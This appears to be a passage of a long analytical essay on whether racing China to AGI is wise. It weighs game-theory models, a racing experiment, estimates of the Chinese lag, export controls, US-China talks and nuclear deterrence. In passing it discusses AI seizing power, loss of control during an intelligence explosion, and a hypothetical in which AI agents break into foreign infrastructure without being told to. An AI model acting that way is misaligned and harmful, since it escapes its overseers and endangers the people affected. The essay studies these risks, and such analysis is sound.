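The effect of restrictions also depends on the critical size. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but with few firms it can also make AGI safer, because they spend some of the extra money on safety. Cutting the supply of computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in a concentrated industry. The authors see more promise in combining fewer competitors with more support for each, or in a cautious public project that encourages private firms to slow down. They also suggest that company leaders who call for regulation while building as fast as they can may be sincere. If common rules would relieve the pressure to keep up, a firm can want them and still refuse to slow down first.

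### Do people behave like this?

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people they recruited online as rival companies in a version of the safe-or-unsafe game. Every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more immediately. If only one player chose it, they got 2.4 and the other got 0.6. If both chose it, they got 2 each, compared with 1 each when both chose Safe.

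A race lasted at least five rounds, after which each extra round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 units of the experiment's currency, and players who tied split them. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe could lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which they chose Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

At the 90% maximum, two players who always chose Unsafe could expect roughly 7 units each over an average race of nine rounds, compared with 59 for two who always chose Safe. Participants still chose Unsafe often.

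The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people from 172 pairs. The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no detectable difference, and a standard test of people's appetite for risk didn't predict who would play Unsafe. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that the best predictor was the opponent's last move. For a player who was level in the race and had just played Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe (*p* = 0.002).

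The evidence for the effect in the title is weaker. When both players had just played Safe, each step a player was ahead cut their odds of playing Unsafe by about a quarter (*p* = 0.048), but this is not statistically significant if the analysis leaves out a player's first move (*p* = 0.11). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the coefficients imply that being ahead slightly raised the odds of playing Unsafe again. The findings are exploratory, and Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading them as cause and effect.

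The setbacks in this experiment hurt only the player who took the risk, and players had no reason besides money to care who won. The experiment therefore provides no direct evidence about enmity or shared catastrophe. It does provide some evidence that people match a rival's carelessness even when doing so is likely to leave them worse off.

### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

People who think a race is unavoidable usually have a prisoner's dilemma in mind, where each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, though both would rather neither raced than both did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from this game and change its payoffs three times. The table shows what one side gets in each version. Only the ranking of the numbers matters.

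| Version of the game | Both hold back | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The usual case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| With the dangers of a race counted | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| With doubts about a decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| With the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

People who assign a lower payoff to both sides racing do so because they think racing adds to several dangers at once. Solving alignment would deal with only one of them, AI seizing power for itself. The others include deliberate misuse by whoever controls the AI, war to stop a rival, and an unintended, gradual handover of decisions to machines. A race also leaves too little time for laws and treaties. If racing doubles the speed of development, safety researchers have half as long to work with each generation of systems before the next one replaces it. Evaluations that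 detect a dangerous system are of little use if the developer won't stop for fear of falling behind.

In the second row, which counts these dangers, racing is still better whatever the other side does. That changes when Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reduce the payoff for racing alone and then raise the payoff for mutual restraint, because cooperation on safety has benefits of its own. The last row is what game theorists call a stag hunt. Hunters who work together catch a stag, but a hunter who expects the others to wander off does better to go after a rabbit alone.

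Someone who firmly believes in a decisive advantage might reject the third row. But it is odd that the dangers reduce the payoff only when both sides race, since a country that races alone could also lose control of its AI. The 2026 forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, by a philosophy teacher, reaches the stag hunt more directly by including the danger of racing alone. In its model, nothing happens if neither side builds superintelligence. If someone builds it, there is a chance of doom for everybody, and otherwise the winner gains what the loser loses. A side that expects the other to hold back should build only if the chance of doom is below *W*/(*W* + *D*), where *W* is how good winning is and *D* is how bad doom is. This threshold is 50% if doom is as bad as winning is good, and 10% if doom is nine times as bad. Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both publicly put the risk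 of doom at 10% or higher.

This formula doesn't include how bad it would be to lose. Fear of losing is a reason to build only when the other side might build, so it can't turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma, but a large enough *W* can. One reader of the post objected that someone who values control over the whole future might think winning is at least as good as doom is bad.

### A reason to attack

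A belief in decisive advantage also gives the side that is behind a reason to use force. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept two assumptions that supporters of racing make about artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They accept that it would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, know this, and put their own survival first. A decisive advantage over a nuclear power would require stopping that power from retaliating. A Chinese or Russian government that saw an American project nearing success would therefore have to expect to lose its nuclear deterrent, and it could act to prevent this only before the project was finished.

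All-out nuclear war would be no better for the attacker than defeat. But a government might think it could attack data centres and chip factories with sabotage, cyberattacks or conventional missiles and keep the conflict limited. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about racing for AI in which the states that fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. They also think that American advocates make matters worse when they speak openly of military superiority, since a rival has no reason to doubt that they mean it.

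They see three ways for a country to race without a serious risk of this kind of war. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then they wouldn't be racing and there would be no need to beat them. It might keep its project secret, but that is unlikely because the project needs huge data centres, a lot of electricity and many staff. Or its rivals might think they could still win, but then the race would be close, leaving the country no lead to use for safety work. If rivals can steal the technology by spying, the lead disappears, and if they can't, they have more reason to attack.

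This is a strong reply to anyone who holds both assumptions, but it is weaker as a prediction. Attacking a nuclear power would be a huge gamble, and a government would have to be confident that it could destroy the lead and that the war would stay small. Many governments may also doubt that superintelligence is close or decisive. The argument does show that some of the danger of racing comes from the rival's fear rather than from the AI. A country that overstates its chances of total victory increases that danger.

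The threat of attack might also prevent a race. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that states should deter one another from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that tried. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might buy time but doubt it would last. Better algorithms would eventually let developers do the work without large, visible data centres, and if projects became hard to hack, states could threaten them only with missiles.

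Katzke and Futerman conclude that, once the risks of war, loss of control and concentrated power at home are included, the race is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those payoffs, a side should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that the other will do the same. With the payoffs in the last row of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's table, the threshold is a third. Checks on compliance would therefore not have to be perfect, although these thresholds are only as reliable as the assumed payoffs.

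### If the rival races anyway

Supporters of racing reply that one side's restraint is useless if the other builds the technology anyway. Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks any agreement would be unstable because a country could break out of it too easily, and one that fell months behind might never catch up. Hunter Ash, whom the forum post also quotes, argues that nuclear weapons are a poor comparison. A country can own them without using them and retaliate if attacked, but according to people who fear AI catastrophe, building a superintelligence is the same as using it. A country that chose not to build one would have nothing to retaliate with.

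Tan gives this reply a mathematical form. If the rival will deploy AGI anyway, a player faces the shared risk of ruin whether or not it deploys too. The risk therefore cancels out of the comparison, and making the catastrophe larger doesn't deter anyone. Tan calls the conditions in which players deploy although they expect to lose by it the "suicide region", and finds that this region grows as the catastrophe gets worse. The risk also cancels out of the payoffs in the forum post when the other side builds. It doesn't cancel when the other side holds back, because nobody would face it if this side held back too. Tan reports that Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), who model the choice before a race has started, find that mutual restraint is stable if the loss from misaligned AI is greater than the advantage of going first.

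Racing can look sensible to a state even if it isn't certain that its rival will race. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't build, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will, which it considers as bad as losing control itself because the result would be either Chinese domination or loss of control. A state that cares only about its own survival will build. But this result depends on how hostile the two states are. If the United States thought Chinese domination was half as bad as extinction, the two options would be about equal.

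Tan proposes to change the payoffs by making developers liable for unsafe deployment and giving the loser part of the winner's prize. Sharing the prize is in effect a contract that reduces enmity by making a rival's win less bad. That contract would be hard to enforce against a winner as powerful as Tan assumes.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a country should do if it is certain its rival will race regardless. They think the case is unrealistic, because a rival's decision to race depends partly on what it sees others doing, and a country that races may persuade its rival that it has to race too. Whether China is racing now is a separate question, and the evidence on it is disputed.

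In the Armstrong model, much depends on whether the rival responds. When two teams have μ = 0.5 and enmity of 1, both choose safety of 0.25 and the risk of disaster is 75%. If one team raises its safety to 0.5 and the other doesn't react, the result fits what supporters of racing expect. The careful team wins only one time in eight, its expected payoff falls by half, and the risk of disaster drops only to 72%.

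If the careful team visibly commits to its safety level in advance, and the other team then makes its own best choice, the other team doesn't need to take as much risk to win. It raises its own safety to about 0.41, and the risk of disaster falls to 56%. The careful team wins a third of the time instead of half, but its expected payoff rises from 0.125 to 0.167, because a win is now much more likely to be a success. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also find that firms can sometimes gain from a credible commitment to go more slowly, because their competitors slow down in response. Making such a commitment credible is difficult, because a rival that can't see inside a laboratory has little reason to relax when its owner promises to be careful.

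## Does speeding up make the preferred side more likely to win?

A side that races accepts extra danger to improve its chance of winning. In the break-even calculation, the amount of danger worth accepting depends on how large that improvement is, and supporters of racing usually assume it is large. The improvement matters on all three tests of success, but it matters on the survival test only if the preferred winner is also the safer one.

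Most of the evidence concerns the United States and China. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, American developers have built every model at the frontier of its capability index since 2023. The American government therefore needs to know whether it would lose its lead by holding back. Suppose the United States would reach advanced AI first 85% of the time if it held back and 90% of the time if it raced. With *v* at 0.5 and a 10% risk of catastrophe from holding back, that five-point gain justifies about two extra points of catastrophe risk, compared with 14 for the 30-point gain in the earlier example.

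### Three ways to stay ahead

A country can stay ahead by speeding up its own work, holding its rival back or sharing less. It can hold its rival back by denying it advanced chips and stopping it from stealing technology. It can share less by publishing fewer methods, keeping its best models private or releasing them later.

In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, Amodei said that the more a country accelerates, "the less time you have to be careful". He thought some acceleration would be necessary, but he liked export controls on chips because they widen the gap without reducing that time.

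Of the ways to secure a lead, only speeding up directly adds much risk of catastrophe. Protecting a model from theft or refusing to sell chips doesn't make the model more dangerous. So someone can believe that a Chinese win would be terrible and still oppose going faster. A large value gap is a reason to want a secure lead, but a reason to accelerate only if the less dangerous ways of getting one are not enough.

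Those other ways have indirect downsides. A rival that cannot catch up has more reason to attack, as Katzke and Futerman argued. Rendall and colleagues warn that secrecy makes it harder for the public to debate the risks. A company that hides its model's reasoning from copycats also hides it from outside researchers looking for signs of misbehaviour. But a company can choose what to keep secret. Amodei said he would be happy for DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, to copy Anthropic's safety methods.

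Advocates often ask for several of these things at once. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", in a statement quoted by Rendall and colleagues. A person could support slowing rivals but oppose accelerating American innovation.

Competition between American companies is different because, as Amodei pointed out, one law can bind all of them. If the law slowed them all equally, a careful company could take more time without falling behind the others.

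### How far behind are Chinese developers?

Researchers usually express the gap as a delay. A Chinese model is seven months behind if it matches what the best American model could do seven months earlier. Epoch AI measures the delay with an index of general ability. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can hack. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers models that anyone can download, including the recent Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. American and British government testers also examined Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Chris McGuire described their conclusion in a discussion published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

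| Source | What it compares | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability of Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| AISI | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| US and UK testers, as the Council on Foreign Relations reports | Hacking ability of Kimi K3 | About 6 months |

The estimates are close, although the trend is less clear. AISI found that open models lagged by 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap in hacking has narrowed. Even when the delay is only a few months, the difference on the hardest tasks can be big. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Kimi K3 was far behind the leading American models at turning known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks.

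All three estimates probably understate the American lead because they use release dates. A late-2026 ChinaTalk analysis points out that OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their strongest models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. Its author personally estimates that this adds two months to the lead, which would bring Epoch AI's average to about nine months.

### What if American companies slowed down?

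The ChinaTalk analysis argues that if America slowed down, China would slow down too, because Chinese developers get some of their speed from following American ones. It estimates that they are about 6 to 7 months behind, and would be about 13 to 14 months behind if they had nobody to follow. It therefore disputes the common fear that China would carry on at the same speed and take the lead.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that the leading American developers have about 16 times the computing power of their Chinese rivals, counting what those rivals rent abroad. Judging by how much computing power has improved models in the past, IFP thinks this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. It estimates that China recovers about six and a half months of that lead through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one.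 This second estimate rests on the little evidence available, such as DeepSeek's published distillation experiments. That leaves a gap of about six and a half months, close to the one that Epoch AI observes.

A ChinaTalk writer suspects that following is worth slightly more than this, and calls it "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind a leader. A company that is a few months behind can buy the same training data much more cheaply, and can hear about or steal techniques that already work. According to Epoch AI, a team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, even though little information about it was public.

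The close match between the predicted and observed gaps has another possible explanation. Chinese developers may be better at getting results from scarce chips, which would also make the gap smaller than their computing power implies, and would mean they depend less on American work. The author finds this unlikely, because companies with more computing power can run more experiments and should find improvements at least as quickly. That is reasonable, but nobody has measured it directly.

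The analysis considers two kinds of slowdown. One restricts what developers can use, for example by capping their computing power or limiting how far AI can automate AI research. The author thinks America would lose a sizable part of its lead this way but probably not all of it, because each further step in ability takes several times more computing power than the last. IFP's figures allow a rough estimate of the loss. If a 16-fold advantage in computing power is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth a little over three. If American companies gave up half their computing power, their lead would shrink from six and a half months to about three, and they would have to give up three-quarters to lose it entirely. This assumes that China keeps gaining as much from following, although a smaller lead would leave it less to copy.

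The other kind of slowdown lets companies keep building but makes them test each model for longer before releasing it. Suppose China gains about six months by learning from released American models, and American companies hold their models back for six more months. Chinese developers would have to wait about six months longer to learn from each new model, so the real gap might stay the same or even grow. But the public might think the gap was closing, because Chinese companies would be releasing models while better American ones were still in testing. A government that watched only released models might panic and abandon the delay.

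Both scenarios depend on how easily a follower can catch up, which may be changing. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%, though it expects them to find ways around the defences. ChinaTalk notes that some of the most useful material is hard to hide. A programmer using an American model to write software can see its edits and tests even if its reasoning is secret, and a rival can train on them. If the defences work, America's lead should grow, but delaying releases would then take less away from China.

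The biggest uncertainty is whether AI will dramatically speed up AI research. IFP's conversion from computing power to months is based on past progress. In *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, Anthropic argues that an advantage in computing power leads to better algorithms, and that this loop will tighten as models do more of the research. If that is right, slowing down just as the loop speeds up could lose much more time than the historical figures suggest. That is also when restricting automated research would do the most for safety.

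Other people worry that China has strengths that no index captures. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI, examines several in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* and concludes that none would matter much during a slowdown. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 still were in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as America, but most of it goes to industry, and electricity cannot replace missing chips. Chinese developers train largely on the same, mostly Western, internet data as American ones.

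Astral Codex Ten's 2025 essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* reaches a similar conclusion from a cruder estimate. It puts America's advantage in computing power at ten to one, equivalent to a lead of one or two years, and argues that safety rules would change the race so little that it isn't clear which side they would help. This applies to ordinary safety rules, and a long pause would use up more of America's lead.

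### Does holding the rival back work?

Some evidence comes from autumn 2026, when American companies tightened their defences against distillation and, on November 19, a US Commerce Department rule on overseas data centres took effect. Chinese developers had been getting around the ban on importing advanced chips by renting chips in other countries. Operators that rent large amounts of computing power to these developers now need a licence, and some existing operators have until February 17, 2027 to get one, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). "SI" stands for "superintelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.

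Some Chinese companies were soon behind schedule. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but an anonymous source told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation had helped delay it, and that the new rule could push it into 2027. Another anonymous source said that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Both claims appear in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The president of Tencent, a much larger company, has publicly admitted that its models would be delayed, according to Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*.

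IFP's figures imply a smaller effect on China as a whole. Mint reports IFP's estimate that rented overseas chips provide nearly a quarter of China's computing power and smuggled chips another fifth. Losing both would leave China with about 55% of its current computing power. At the conversion rate used above, that would add a little under three months to the American lead. Stopping all distillation would add more than twice that. These rough numbers suggest that America could gain more time by protecting its models than many people expect it to gain from a sprint.

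Chinese companies are also adapting. Z.ai says a new design lets its GLM-5.4 match models about three times its size. Alibaba's chief executive says in The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026) that the company is training its next models on its own chips. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have reportedly stockpiled advanced Nvidia chips, so the rule will hurt smaller companies more. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 would be a critical year for finding out whether Chinese chips can handle long training runs.

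In 2025 Amodei thought that China would probably catch up in chips within 10 to 15 years, but that this hardly mattered because the critical period would end by 2030 at the latest. The case for export controls therefore depends on advanced AI arriving soon. If it takes twenty years, the controls might mainly speed up the growth of a Chinese chip industry that America cannot restrict.

### Is China racing?

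Spending heavily on AI isn't the same as accepting less caution in order to arrive first, and the evidence about China's motives is mixed.

Anthropic's *2028* argues that the Chinese Communist Party is highly motivated to make China the leading AI power. It says Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, and that the Chinese military buys commercial models, including DeepSeek's, and plans to use AI to overtake American forces. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, and the paper asks the US government for tighter chip controls, measures against distillation and help selling American AI abroad, all of which would benefit its business. The facts it lists show ambition, but a government could do all of these things without cutting corners to reach advanced AI first.

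Chinese companies are more openly competitive. In June 2026 Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable model by early 2027, and the head of Z.ai replied that it "won't take that long", according to Mint. ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* called Xi Jinping's speech in July his biggest on AI so far.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing and do not yet see the level of secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, who concluded in a 2026 book chapter that "US-associated actors" had almost entirely constructed the story that China is racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance. The Astral Codex Ten essay describes China's strategy as "fast follow", accepting being a year or two behind on models while it builds up its chip industry and uses AI in factories, robots and weapons.

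China's treatment of American chips supports this reading. The United States allows Nvidia to sell China the H200, which is powerful but not cutting-edge. Beijing has in effect blocked imports of it to encourage companies to buy Chinese chips, according to Mint. A government that expected the race to end within two or three years would probably want every chip it could get. Beijing's choice makes more sense if it expects a long competition in which self-reliance matters more than speed. It could still change its mind, and Mint reports that many H200s are said to be sitting in Hong Kong.

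China is competing and its companies want to catch up, but there is little public evidence that its government is rushing to build superintelligence. Even Anthropic objects to the word "race", because it wrongly suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good.

### Who benefits from the race story?

In an April 2026 paper, Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors traced how American technology companies have used the idea of a race with China to win support for their policies. Transformer, which one of the co-authors edits, published an account by another. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer of an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

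Two defence contractors used the race argument to push for a larger Pentagon budget for AI. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as America. Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, said that either America or its adversaries would own AI. Over the same period, Scale won a $249 million defence contract and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The timing doesn't prove that they won the contracts because of the argument.

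Others in the industry have cited the threat from China to support different policies. The investor Marc Andreessen, in an essay against AI safety regulation, called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI. Amodei uses the threat to argue for tighter export controls, while the chipmaker Nvidia argues that selling fewer chips to China creates customers for its Chinese competitor Huawei. Since people cite the same threat to argue for both selling chips to China and restricting their sale, it doesn't settle much by itself, and each proposal needs its own evidence.

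The fear of losing an AGI race isn't unfounded just because some people benefit from promoting it, and commercial interests don't fully explain it. Open Philanthropy, Transformer's main funder, also funded RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, two research organisations that Transformer lists among the apparent influences on the Biden administration's thinking. The foundation has therefore funded both research that apparently shaped this fear and journalism that criticises it.

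### Would an American sprint provoke China?

Rendall and colleagues fear that talk of a race could make China start one. Nobody has tested this, and it is hard to see how anyone could, since no one can observe what China would have done if the United States had spoken differently.

Chinese commentary shows how easily American actions can look hostile. In September 2026, after Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace, experts told the state-run *Global Times* that both the companies asking to slow down and the officials refusing to were trying to contain China. One of them, Ma Jihua, said that no company would really slow down and that each wanted the others to stop while it kept going. The Russian state outlet Sputnik relayed these remarks in *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026). State media are a poor guide to what Chinese leaders privately believe. But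 Amodei's essay also asked for tighter chip controls, so the suspicion had some basis, and combining the two requests may reassure nobody.

Export controls could also be provocative. Experts told AFP that the latest restrictions gave Beijing more reason to develop its own chips. Anthropic responds to such concerns by saying that China's big chip programmes began years before the controls. Both can be true, since controls can lead a country that already wants to make its own chips to spend more on them.

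An American sprint would also speed China up, even if it provoked no reaction. If Chinese developers learn from American models, faster American progress gives them better models to learn from sooner. In the extreme case where China always stays seven months behind, a sprint brings advanced AI forward for both countries, which leaves everyone less time to prepare and doesn't extend the American lead. The real effect is probably less extreme, but it still means that speeding up adds less to the lead than it appears to, at least until the United States stops its work from leaking.

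### Talks between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The channel could matter if, for example, an American company's AI agents broke into Chinese infrastructure without being told to and Beijing had to decide whether it was under attack. Neither government has publicly defined what counts as an incident.

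Before the two leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Afterwards he told CNBC they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains this promise. China's account mentions more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. It is unclear whether the dialogue held its planned November session.

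People disagree about whether an American lead helps US-China talks on AI safety. Anthropic says the talks have the best prospects when America is far ahead. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks Trump's confidence in the lead gives him more room to approve them, though he considers an arms-control treaty for AI very unlikely for now. But Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the lead, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A lead may therefore make a government less willing to make concessions, even if it becomes more willing to talk.

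The Shenzhen summit came three days after the US announced new chip restrictions. China threatened countermeasures but still welcomed Trump warmly. This suggests that holding a rival back doesn't have to end cooperation immediately. However, it is only one case, and China had other reasons to keep Trump friendly, including a trade truce due to expire in January.

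## Would the first to arrive control what follows?

A lead is worth extra danger only if whoever holds it can shape what happens next. The break-even calculation has so far assumed this. The assumption matters most for the values and legitimacy tests, which depend on who ends up in control. It also affects the survival test, because a careful winner only postpones the danger if it can't stop a careless rival from finishing a few months later.

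### How a few months could turn into control

A decisive strategic advantage, in Bostrom's sense, requires far more than ordinary superiority. The United States has the strongest armed forces in the world but doesn't have such an advantage.

The usual route to such a lead begins when AI can do AI research. Each generation then helps build the next one faster, which researchers call an intelligence explosion. If the rival stays exactly six months behind, the gap in ability still widens as progress speeds up, because more progress happens in each six months.

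Aschenbrenner expects vastly superhuman AI about a year after AGI, according to a digest, *Summary of Situational Awareness*. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he writes that a billion automated scientists would then develop a century's worth of military technology in less than ten years. Robots would build more robot factories, and the leader's economy might grow by tens of percent a year.

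He compares the result to the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, but the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology. The ground war lasted 100 hours, and 292 coalition soldiers died in the whole campaign, compared with 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis.

If a century of progress takes ten years, a lead of two or three years equals 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress, which fits the Gulf War comparison. But at that rate a lead of seven months, the average that Epoch AI measures, equals only about six years, and we can't infer from the Gulf War whether six years would be decisive. For a lead that short, Aschenbrenner relies on the intelligence explosion itself. He thinks "mere months" could separate roughly human-level AI from far more capable AI, whose hacking alone might shut down an opponent's military.

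### Could the loser catch up?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum picture AI progress as a series of numbered levels. Supporters of racing seem to imagine that at some level, AI lets its owner dominate everyone one level below. But progress may be smoother, so that domination requires, for example, being at level 30 when everyone else is at level 15. In that case, the size of the lead matters more than arriving first.

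A gap that size may be hard to open. If each improvement takes more computing power and data than the last, advancing the frontier takes more resources than catching up with it. The follower can also train on the leader's answers or steal the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level cybersecurity scale, on which a developer at the top level can withstand the highest-priority operations of the best-resourced states. People generally put AI companies at level two or three, and a company probably couldn't reach four or five within a few months. The thief would still need the skill to run the model and improve it.

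Aschenbrenner accepts that theft is a danger. In 2024 he thought China could easily infiltrate American laboratories. A stolen copy of an automated AI researcher would let China start its own intelligence explosion, and China might finish first if it took less care. By his own account, then, arriving first gives the winner little control over what follows if it can't keep its secrets.

The trailing country could also sabotage the leader's data centres, a danger Katzke and Futerman describe. But the leader might preserve its lead despite all these obstacles. AI could help companies secure their systems, and if better algorithms kept leading to better algorithms, the leader might pull away before anyone could copy it.

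Even then, a decisive strategic advantage requires some person or group to stay in charge of the AI, and a very fast intelligence explosion makes that less likely. So a country is most likely to lose control of its own systems in the same scenario that gives it the most power over others. In the break-even calculation, this belongs in d_race, the risk of catastrophe from racing.

### From better models to power

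A lead in AI could become military power in two ways, according to Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*. The leader might find a "wonder weapon" that disables an enemy's command systems and overwhelms its defences, or it might gain strength through faster science and more productive factories.

The second way looks slow. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead would put China in a position to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. In *The Race to What?* (2026), Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, objected that a better model doesn't produce drones. Someone has to mine the minerals, build the factories, train the engineers and organise the military units. Bauschard would worry about a specific gap, such as Chinese AI that could attack American weapons while American AI could neither detect the attacks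 nor repair the damage. A government learns much less from knowing who ranks higher overall.

History gives some reason to doubt that the first to arrive would control what follows. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2023 study by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who looked at earlier general-purpose technologies and thought it unlikely that a country could quickly turn AI advances into military dominance. Robotics has also progressed more slowly than software, which limits how fast a winner could build weapons in large numbers.

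Anthropic expects faster results. It says that a government could deploy a new hacking or autonomous targeting ability in weeks, which is plausible for software. But it also says that a country with slightly worse models could come out ahead by using them more widely in its economy and security services and selling them more cheaply abroad.

Anthropic objects to the idea of a finish line, but it also says a lead can reinforce itself. It describes a loop between computing power and better algorithms, and it expects better AI to attract allies and allies to enlarge the market for American AI. The company hopes to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. If that lead kept growing, the lack of a finish line would do little to help the country behind. Anthropic, which would profit from the policies it recommends, doesn't show that the cycle would continue once rivals responded.

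### Would nuclear weapons still deter?

Nuclear weapons may be the biggest obstacle to domination. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a couple of years would overcome them, because better sensors would find submarines, mouse-sized drones would sabotage missiles, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. LawAI, a research institute, points out that a country able to do all this would become the only nuclear power and could annex territory or demand tribute. The institute is unsure whether nuclear arsenals would be so easy to disable.

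The political scientist James Fearon thinks the first country to reach advanced AI would not control what follows. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a volume from Perry World House and the RAND Corporation, he argues that to escape nuclear retaliation, a country would need either a first strike that destroyed the whole enemy arsenal or an almost perfect defence, because a few surviving warheads can destroy cities.

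A first strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at about the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to work, and nobody could rehearse them under real conditions. Fearon doesn't see how even a superintelligent system could reliably estimate the strike's chance of success without such tests. The weaker country could also make a strike harder by adding decoys, moving submarines to inland lakes such as Lake Baikal, or smuggling small nuclear bombs into the attacker's country in advance, which even a perfect missile shield wouldn't stop.

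Economic growth wouldn't solve the problem either. North Korea has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population, but the United States has failed to stop its weapons programme. Fearon says nuclear weapons have changed major conflicts from wrestling matches, which the stronger side wins, into auctions. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger one.

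His argument applies to countries that have well-protected nuclear weapons and are defending something vital. He accepts that AGI could help a country seize less important territory, and that it could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and the first country to reach AGI might be able to dominate those that no nuclear power protects. It could therefore have a lot of control over what happens to other countries, even if China and America remained safe from each other.

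Rendall and colleagues suggest that people who speculate about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. Fearon answers this kind of objection. He argues that if we can assume AGI has any ability the laws of physics allow, there is no point in racing for it, because nobody could safely trust any government with it, including their own.

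### What would the winner do next?

In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern asks what would happen if the United States got AGI a year before China, and China hadn't stolen it. The first AGI would prove that it can be done, and other countries would rush to build their own. The United States could try to wreck Chinese AI projects by hacking them, ask the United Nations to ban rival systems and approve air strikes on mainland China, or sell China a licence. The easiest option would be to enjoy a year of rapid growth and do nothing, but then China would get AGI as well.

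Gwern compares the race to AGI with the Manhattan Project. America had the only atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. The mathematician John von Neumann wanted to bomb Moscow first, which might in theory have preserved the monopoly, but no American government was going to do it. Some supporters of racing might reply that the AGIs will find a better plan. Gwern calls that unserious if the only workable plans are ones the government would refuse to carry out.

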